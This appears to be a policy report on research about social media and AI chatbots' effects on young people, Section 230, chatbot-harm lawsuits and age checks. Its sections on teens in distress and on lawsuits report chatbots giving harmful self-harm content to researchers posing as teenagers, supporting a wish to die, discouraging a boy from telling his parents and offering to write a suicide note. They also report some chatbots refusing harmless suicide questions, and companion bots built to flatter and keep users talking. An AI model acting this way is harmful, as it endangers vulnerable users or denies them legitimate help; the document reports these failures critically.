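In the best-known experiment, run before the 2018 midterm elections, a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The team then randomly chose whom to pay to deactivate from among those who wanted less than $102. Deactivating improved people's well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, according to results published in 2020.

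Two larger trials followed before the 2020 election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who stayed away for six weeks with people who stayed away for only the first week. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and the same time off Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, the group closest to the teenage girls campaigners worry about. But that finding was exploratory, and none of these trials included minors.

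Participants in the trials also know they are being paid to log off, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do, which would overstate the benefit. The trials could instead understate the benefit, because someone who leaves alone still has friends who organise everything on the platform. Braghieri and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their own method, which measures what happens when a whole community gets Facebook at once. If network effects matter as much as parents say, a common age limit could achieve more than experiments on individuals suggest.

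### Teenagers and the 0.4%

The most quoted figure about teenagers comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, who analysed surveys of more than 300,000 adolescents and parents in Britain and the United States, collected between 2007 and 2016. Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019) reports that differences in digital technology use account for at most 0.4% of the differences in teenagers' well-being. This implies a negative correlation of at most about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above the average would score at most about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being.

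Being bullied was linked to poor well-being 4.3 times as strongly as screen use was, and smoking marijuana 2.7 times as strongly. The link for eating potatoes was nearly as strong as the link for screen use, and the link for wearing glasses was stronger. Potatoes are unlikely to make teenagers unhappy, so a correlation this small could easily come from something else, such as family income. Such factors can also hide a real effect.

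The data could be analyzed in over 600 million ways, and Orben said a researcher who wanted to could find positive links, negative links or none. This explains much of the disagreement among researchers who use the same surveys.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt objects that such an average lumps Instagram together with television and girls together with boys. He argues that the link is larger for girls who use social media heavily, and points out that depression rose sharply as social media spread. Braghieri and colleagues cite an 83% increase between 2008 and 2018 in the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year. Haidt's critics answer that many other things changed in those years and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online.

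The debate was still going in April 2026, shortly after Haidt published an essay called "Seven Lines of Evidence Against Social Media", which drew partly on recent jury verdicts against Meta. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026), called the essay a victory lap and cited a new Pew study that he thought undercut the panic. The verdicts add little to the scientific evidence because a jury decides whether one company wronged one plaintiff, not how social media affects teenagers in general.

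Studies that follow the same children over time are more useful. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed 11,876 American children for three years from age 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations. Depressive symptoms did not predict more social media use afterwards, which counts against the idea that unhappiness fully explains the link. But *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* (Hales), a three-year study of 653 teenagers, found that girls who took up social media early had higher self-esteem and that early users did not spend less time with friends. These results can both be true because self-esteem and depressive symptoms are different measures.

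Haidt is right that the 0.4% figure does not settle the matter, and the better studies mostly support his view. But the effects they find are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the public debate suggests. An average can hide serious harm to a minority, and the Facebook study found the worst effects among students already at risk of mental illness.

### How many young people confide in chatbots

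Surveys of chatbot use give very different numbers, mostly because they ask different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Has ever used a chatbot | 64% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Uses one daily | 28% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Has used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
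| RAND, November 2025 | Americans aged 12 to 21 | Has asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Ages 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |

The figures in the first and third rows cannot both be right for the same population, because everyone who has used a companion chatbot has used a chatbot. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, counted general-purpose chatbots as companions if teenagers talked to them about their day. Pew found that only about 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A legislator who hears that three-quarters of teenagers have an AI companion should ask how the survey defined "companion".

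*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 620,699 ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that the share about mental health depended heavily on the definition. It was 0.21% when a real person had to be explicitly seeking help, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when any mention of the subject counted. The study reports no ages, although its abstract describes the users as adolescents.

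The RAND survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), is the most careful of those in the table. It covered 1,009 young people, about a third of them adults. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. Of those who had, 63.3% had told nobody about it and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on parents noticing.

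Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people. In most countries, users were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or low one, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. A survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life found that over a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion. Most of those who did found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives, according to *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026). Both surveys included adults, so neither gives a rate for minors.

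### Whether companions make people lonely

Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others in Gallup's survey. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots affect their social lives, or something else explains both.

Teenagers who use companion chatbots can be lonelier on average than those who don't, even if the chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that half of them start using a companion chatbot, as do a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, but only because lonely teenagers were more likely to start using a chatbot.

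In *I am here for you* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang report one of the few randomised experiments with minors. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation about being ignored in a group project. In one version the chatbot spoke warmly and promised always to be there, and in the other it was supportive but said that AI has no feelings. Children more often preferred the warm version. Those who did had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other version or liked both.

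On a five-point scale, the children rated the warm chatbot 3.62 for emotional closeness and the plainer one 2.83. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, much larger than any effect of social media on well-being mentioned above. But the children read transcripts and did not use either chatbot, so the experiment shows which style attracts them but doesn't measure the effects of using it.

*AI Technology Panic* (Huang et al., 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict later mental health problems. Nagata's team found the opposite for social media. Huang's result would be reassuring if it held for today's companion chatbots, but the study measured dependence on AI in general.

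Adults have been easier to study. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They found some evidence that people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company, and that people who used them more later felt lonelier. The second result appeared with a single question about emotional isolation but not with a broader measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

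In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with their chatbots at the start tended to stay engaged, and those who stayed engaged had slightly lower well-being. Through this continued engagement, initial use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Less in-person time with people accounted for most of the link between engagement and well-being.

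The researchers conclude that chatbots may be displacing human company, but they asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they cannot show which came first. Heavier users were also less likely to return for that survey, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for their missing answers.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the chatbot's mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

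*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. Headlines about the trial tend to rely on this result, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how long each person talked to the chatbot. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* adds that findings from adults do not automatically apply to adolescents, who may be more sensitive to a chatbot that seems human.

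The average effect of companion chatbots may matter less than who is using them. Among 404 regular users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, problematic use and the size of a person's social network helped explain it. A shy teenager with two good friends and a teenager with none could react very differently to the same product.

### How chatbots answer teenagers in distress

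Researchers can test a chatbot without putting any child at risk by posing as a teenager. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews these tests. Zuromski, Meagher and their two colleagues all work at Crisis Text Line, whose human volunteers answer messages from people in crisis, so they have experience of the problem and also some stake in the findings.

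In tests with imaginary teenagers, most chatbots offered crisis resources, and newer models were much better than older ones at responding to direct statements of suicidal intent. They did worse when the teenager hinted at that intent or revealed it gradually over several messages, as adolescents often do. In one test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and got harmful content 44% of the time. In another, 30% of the chatbots supported a fictional girl's veiled wish to die.

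Companion chatbots generally did worse than general-purpose ones and offered fewer referrals to help. Zuromski and colleagues suggest this is because makers design companion chatbots for engagement and emotional connection, which can conflict with setting limits in a crisis. If so, this is where Benioff's complaint about social media most clearly applies to AI.

Chatbots can also be too careful. Some refuse to answer harmless questions about suicide. In one study, only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. Referring users to a crisis line may not help much either. In interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none said they had called a crisis line, and some found the referral distressing.

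These tests show that the products can fail badly. The 44% figure doesn't measure how often real children receive harmful answers, because the campaigners chose the questions and most children never ask anything similar. None of the youth-focused tests used real conversations with young people. According to Zuromski and colleagues, no study has followed young users over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide.

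### What deaths and case reports can show

At Davos, Benioff was referring to the deaths of teenagers. A 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot, and a 16-year-old died in 2025 after a chatbot had discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Families have sued over such deaths. The transcripts are important because they show how the product replied to a child in danger, and a company can fix such replies without waiting for epidemiological research.

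An individual case can show that a harm is possible and suggest how it happened, but not how common it is. Suppose 10 million teenagers use chatbots and 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 1,000 users would die each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, there would be 1,050 deaths. If they lowered it by 5%, there would be 950, and the 50 teenagers who survived because of a chatbot would not appear in any case report. In all three scenarios, journalists could find hundreds of bereaved families and some disturbing transcripts.

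Collections of cases have the same limitation. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which severe outcomes occurred disproportionately among adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, but newspapers are also more likely to report a child's death than an adult's breakdown. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorts Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and companion chatbots into 53 topics, including attachment, dependence and trouble at school. It is a good guide to what can go wrong, but people who have no problem with a chatbot have little reason to post about it.

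The closest figure to a count comes from OpenAI, which reports that more than a million ChatGPT users a week, about 0.15% of the total, show signs of possible suicidal planning. The figure covers users of all ages, depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. One in five American high-school students said in a 2023 government survey that they had considered attempting suicide, so any product used by hundreds of millions of people will reach many who are already at risk.

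The number still matters because if ChatGPT answered badly in only 1% of these users' conversations, more than 10,000 people a week would get a bad answer at a dangerous moment. The figure would be far more useful if OpenAI published it separately for minors and reported what happened after those conversations.

### Benefits

In the RAND survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful, though only 25% found it very helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that people may be rating flattery rather than good advice. Chatbots asked to judge possible replies to a distressed person tended to overrate the ones that sounded warm, including some that suicide experts considered inappropriate.

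But many of these young people have no therapist. About four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. A mediocre answer from a chatbot may be better than none, as long as it is not dangerous. Chatbots also do not seem to be simply replacing doctors, since young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot too.

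Zhang and colleagues report that some studies have found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness and help people feel heard. Earlier research suggests that teenagers use them to explore their identity and rehearse difficult conversations. Nobody has shown that these benefits last for minors.

Social media also has benefits. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always scrolled when they were lonely, and those who did rated it almost as helpful as others rated seeing a friend in person. These ratings describe how much it helped in the moment, but respondents with strong in-person friendships were less lonely overall. About 93% of all respondents had at least one such friendship.

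### The evidence side by side

| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments | Several, on adults, lasting weeks. Leaving improves well-being by about 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations | A four-week trial on adults found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation. Minors have judged transcripts |
| Natural experiments | Facebook's spread made college students' mental health worse by 0.085 standard deviations | Nothing comparable |
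| Following the same minors over time | More use predicts slightly more depressive symptoms, but one smaller study found higher self-esteem in girls | Mental health problems predict later dependence on AI, but not the reverse |
| Severe harm to individual children | Documented cases | Documented cases, and tests in which chatbots give dangerous answers |
| Average harm to minors | Probably real and small, with moderate evidence | Unknown |
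| Danger to a child in crisis | Real, but hard to separate from what other users do | Well established as a possibility, with no reliable rate |

Much of the evidence that social media does some harm to the average young user comes from adults, but it is still clearly stronger than the evidence that chatbots do. The evidence of harm from chatbots is strongest for a much smaller group, children who are already in distress. A company can be responsible for failing those children even if its product is harmless or helpful to everyone else, and it can find out how its chatbot answers them without another ten years of surveys.

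## Liability: Section 230 and the lawsuits over harm to minors

A family that sues a chatbot company has to prove that the company's product harmed their child, not that chatbots harm the average child. The claim can still fail if the law shields the company from it. Benioff believes the law does. In remarks at Davos reported by Quartz, he said that if a large language model coaches a child into suicide, its makers are "not responsible because of Section 230".

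### What Section 230 covers

Section 230's main sentence sets three conditions for immunity. The company must run an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app. The claim must treat the company as the "publisher or speaker" of the information, for example by blaming it for leaving a post up. And the information must come from "another information content provider".

This last condition matters most for AI. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a company can lose its protection for something it created jointly with a user.

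Suppose a 15-year-old with an eating disorder reads in an app that she would be happier if she ate less. She becomes seriously ill, and her parents sue the company behind the app.

If another user wrote the sentence, the company has a strong defence, because the parents are blaming it for publishing somebody else's words. They can still sue the author if they can find out who that is.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform when it recommends a post. The traditional view is that choosing what to show people is part of publishing. A federal appeals court took that view in *M.P. v. Meta* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey of the rulings, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). But another appeals court let a family sue TikTok in 2024, reasoning that a feed chosen by an algorithm may be the platform's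 own product. A New York court rejected that reasoning a year later and warned that it would expose platforms to practically unlimited liability. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but it decided the case on other grounds.

When a chatbot writes the sentence, there is no other user to blame. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, agrees that it does not protect a chatbot's own words, according to Brown's *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*. GZERO Media reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing.

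The companies' best reply is that a chatbot only "remixes" text that other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that this defense should fail whenever the chatbot produces a false statement that did not exist in any form before. The same reasoning supports the girl's parents, since nobody else had given her that advice about her own life. It is weaker if the chatbot quoted a web page word for word, or if a user wrote an insult and asked the model to correct the spelling.

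### What courts have decided about AI

The most relevant ruling, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Victims of an investment scam said that the scammers had made their ads with Meta's generative AI tools. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claims on Section 230 grounds. The judge wrote that if a scammer asked for an ad promising huge returns and the tool generated fraudulent slogans of its own, the scammer did not invent that language and "it was all Meta".

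Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented. A company that merely contributed to an unlawful ad is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, but the ad's creator is liable for some claims even without knowing. But the judge assumed the victims' account was true, as judges do at this stage, and no other court has to follow the decision. An AI tool that only suggests keywords or finds an audience for an ad still has protection.

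A lawsuit against Musk's xAI could test how Section 230 applies in a harder situation, where the user and the model both contribute to the content. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that the company's chatbot, Grok, turned photographs of them into sexual images, as Miller reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026). In such a case, a user supplies the photograph and the request, but the model makes the image.

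Benioff's claim is therefore probably wrong about a chatbot's own words, though no appeals court appears to have settled the question. Quinn Emanuel found that courts were mostly deciding chatbot cases under ordinary product liability, negligence and defamation law, often without discussing Section 230. By July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) also saw judges growing more reluctant to dismiss claims about generative AI under the section.

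AI companies have not always tried to use Section 230. After ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025 by arguing that its warnings would stop a reasonable person from taking the answer as fact. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that this approach was tactical, because it let OpenAI win without risking a bad precedent on Section 230. Google has been less successful under ordinary defamation law. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue it over false accusations by its chatbot Bard, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

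Abolishing Section 230, as Benioff has often proposed, would therefore change much more for social media than for chatbots. The girl's parents would gain a claim against a platform that hosted another user's post, but they probably already have one against a chatbot maker.

### Suing over the design of social media

Families and states have got around Section 230 by suing over how platforms work. Under product-liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable change would have made the product safer. A company can also be liable for failing to warn customers about a danger. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents sued after a high-speed crash killed three young men, objecting to a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. A federal appeals court allowed the suit, which was about the filter Snap had built and not about anything a user had posted.

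The same approach fits an endless feed less well, because the feed would have nothing to show without other people's posts. Thousands of plaintiffs have still brought such claims in coordinated proceedings in California's state and federal courts. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their products as a child. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

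The day before, New Mexico had won a different kind of case against Meta. A jury found that the company had hidden the full extent of the mental health harm its apps caused, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August a judge declared Meta a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). The state plans to spend the money on young people's mental health and on education about social media (KUNM, *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers*, 2026). The judge also held that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms or features meant to increase engagement.

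Four days later Meta lost an appeal in the federal litigation. It had wanted the appeals court to rule on Section 230 before any trial, but the court held that Meta had to wait. Some 2,400 suits could therefore go ahead without a ruling on what the section covers (Stanciuc, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, 2026).

The delay matters because a small company may not be able to afford a defence that only works at the end of a trial. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that the main benefit of Section 230 was getting weak cases dismissed as early as possible. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects services to remove more lawful posts to avoid being sued. This objection to the ruling is fair, though it applies better to a small forum than to Meta.

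The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August. The states sought $1.4 trillion and accused Meta of deliberately making its platforms addictive to children and of collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. Eight days after the trial opened, and before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the amount at $17 billion, but later reporting put it at $18 billion. Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use and stop sending notifications during school hours.

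| Case | Stage reached in 2026 | Amount | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman in Los Angeles against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict, which Meta is contesting | $6 million from both companies | Under an hour |
| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | Jury verdict and judge's order | $942 million | 6 days |
| 47 states against Meta | Settlement | $17 billion | 103 days |
| New Mexico against Meta, privacy and content moderation on Facebook | Jury verdict and judge's order | $25 billion | 152 days |

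The last column uses Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. Investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) describes the $25 billion order, which came in October from a separate case that was not about minors.

The single family's case produced by far the smallest sum. A state can claim penalties on behalf of all its residents when a company misleads the public, without proving what made any particular child ill. But the family's verdict showed how juries might decide the other 2,400 suits, which probably strengthened the states' position in the negotiations.

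### Garcia and the Character.AI settlements

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major chatbot case of this kind. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn users about its dangers.

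In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She held that the company plausibly owed users a duty of care because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's affectionate manner, which is both a design choice and a way of speaking.

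Garcia was among the parents who settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. The settlements spared the families years of litigation, but also meant that no jury decided whether the design was defective. No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling either, so other judges may follow her reasoning but don't have to.

### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help and offered to write a suicide note. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped their case with about a dozen others and paused all of them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

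The group of lawsuits has grown quickly. At a July hearing, lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No jury had yet heard the Raines' case.

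Many of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A law that protected only minors would not have covered the three adults.

States are now using their approach to Meta against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and that its models flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents, which makes the attack on Hugging Face part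 of a consumer-protection case.

### The companies' defences

OpenAI's main defence in *Raine* is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. In a filing that Bloomberg Law reported in November 2025, the company says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm for several years before using it. The earlier risk factors are relevant, but they do not rule out the chatbot as a further cause. The referrals show that OpenAI had a safeguard and that it often worked, but a jury could also conclude that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and still continued the conversation.

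In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker when the person in danger is the user, who may have told the chatbot about the danger.

Character.AI's motion to dismiss argued that the First Amendment barred the families' claims because they attacked expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Users also have a right to receive information. If chatbot answers had no constitutional protection, a government could forbid chatbots to express political views it disliked. That concern is serious for censorship laws, but less so for a lawsuit over an app that had no way of responding to a suicidal child. Conway was not prepared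 to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

Free speech and Section 230 are also awkward defences to combine, because a company using Section 230 says that the words belong to someone else, while a company using the First Amendment usually says that they are its own. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to treat social-media feeds as the platforms' speech, comparing them to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The ruling is on appeal. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) argues that such a feed should at least have Section 230 protection. The firm warns that features which generate new content may end up with neither protection.

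### Bills on AI liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023, which would remove the section's protection against claims involving generative AI. That would settle the argument over whether the section protects chatbots, but the bill's wording is broad. A forum that used a model to translate a user's post might lose protection for the post, even if the translation was accurate. A narrower bill would remove protection only for what the model added.

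The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn or breaking an express promise about the product. The federal government and the states could sue too. A company that deploys someone else's model would be liable if it substantially changed the model or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contract terms to escape liability and let states adopt stronger protections.

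The bill's main advantage over current law is certainty. The Raines already have a product liability claim, but OpenAI can dispute whether software that generates text is a product. Families would still have to prove causation under the bill.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish details about how the model works and where it fails. This protection is reasonable when a trained person checks the answer, but it would make no sense for a chatbot that a child uses alone. Congress has passed none of these bills.

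### Paying for harm or preventing it

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm even if regulators don't know how to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and would prevent five deaths, and a court would award $10 million for each death. A company that expects to pay those awards in full would avoid $50 million in damages by installing the safeguard. The table changes one assumption at a time.

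| What happens after a death | Damages the safeguard saves | Worth $30 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Every family sues and wins at once | $50 million | Yes |
| Only half the families win | $25 million | No |
| Half win, and courts double the damages | $50 million | Yes |
| Every family wins after five years, while the company earns 10% a year on the money | $31 million | Barely |
| An insurer pays, and charges the same premium with or without the safeguard | $0 | No |

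The safeguard is worth having in every row, since it costs $30 million and prevents $50 million of harm. Punitive damages can make up for cases that families lose or never bring, but only if courts set them at roughly the right amount.

The most difficult part for plaintiffs is proof, because in most civil cases they have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example, chatbots raise the number of suicides among 10 million teenagers from 1,000 to 1,050 a year. The chance that a chatbot caused any one of the 1,050 deaths is 50 in 1,050, or about 5%. On statistics alone, every family would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 50 additional deaths. This is why the transcripts matter so much in *Raine*, and why a state's claim about misleading statements is easier to win.

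Lawsuits are also slow. The states sued Meta in 2023 over features that had been in use for years. AI models change faster, so a jury may judge one that the company has already withdrawn. The verdict can still affect how the company designs the next model, but it comes too late to protect children who used the old one.

Insurance could help if insurers inspected chatbots and charged safer companies less, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But in July 2026 Claims Journal reported growing interest among insurers in excluding AI from their policies. An uninsured start-up with $2 million in the bank cannot pay a $10 million award, so the threat of such an award deters it less than it deters OpenAI. Some makers of companion chatbots are small companies, and a rule that applies before release would influence them more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit.

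The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when a company knows more about the danger than a regulator does, but that regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both arguments apply to chatbot makers, which hold the transcripts but are hard to sue successfully. There is a good case for setting a few minimum duties in advance and relying on liability for harms those duties miss.

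Liability may also discourage companies from studying their products' effects on children, because lawyers used Meta's knowledge of the harm against it. Quinn Emanuel advises companies that the records they keep now may shape their liability later. A legal duty to test and report would remove the option of not studying those effects.

### Which executives accept liability

Benioff accepts liability most plainly, and the product liability he recommended in September may not require a new statute. Zuckerberg cites existing liability as an argument against new rules, but Meta's conduct in court weakens that argument. In Los Angeles, the company asked to win the whole case under Section 230, and it faced the *Bouck* claims over text that its own AI tools had allegedly written. Defendants are entitled to use their legal defences, but a chief executive who cites liability as the reason to avoid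 regulation should be willing to say which claims his company would accept.

Altman told senators in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. OpenAI sought protection from state AI laws in 2025 but supported liability for severe harms in 2026. However, a teenager's death would probably not be among the severe risks it lists. The Raines' claim depends on ordinary product law, which OpenAI is contesting.

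Anthropic has moved from liability towards regulation. In July 2024 it asked California to remove most of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before any harm occurred, and instead to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe, with the quality of their safety plans counting for or against them. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model before it causes harm. That is the better position for biological weapons, but neither proposal was designed to address harm to children from companion chatbots.

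## Age checks and age limits

Before a company can treat children differently, it has to find out which of its users are children. Many services ask for a date of birth and accept the answer without checking it. The more reliable kinds of age assurance require more personal data, from adults as well as children.

### Five ways to establish age

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails | Who bears the cost |
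|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth the user types | The same date | Children lie | Nobody at sign-up; later, the children who get through |
| Prediction from behaviour | Stated age, age of the account, hours of use, sometimes posts | A probability that the user is a minor | Some adults behave like teenagers, and the reverse | The company, and adults who have to prove their age |
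| Facial estimation | A selfie or short video | An estimated age | Errors are most common near the age limit | The company, which pays for checks, and users, who give up a face scan |
| Identity document | A passport or driving licence, often with a selfie | A date of birth | Children borrow documents, and some adults have none | Users, above all if the documents leak |
| App store or device | The age on the account that runs the phone | An age range | Children use a parent's phone or a web browser | Apple, Google and the parents who set up the phone |

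A child who gives a false birth date at sign-up can appear older to a platform for years. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by Australia's online safety regulator, gives the example of a 12-year-old who claims to be 14 when signing up. Two years later, the platform treats the child as 16. Some platforms turn away anyone who enters an under-age birth date, but let the same person try again with an earlier date a few hours later.

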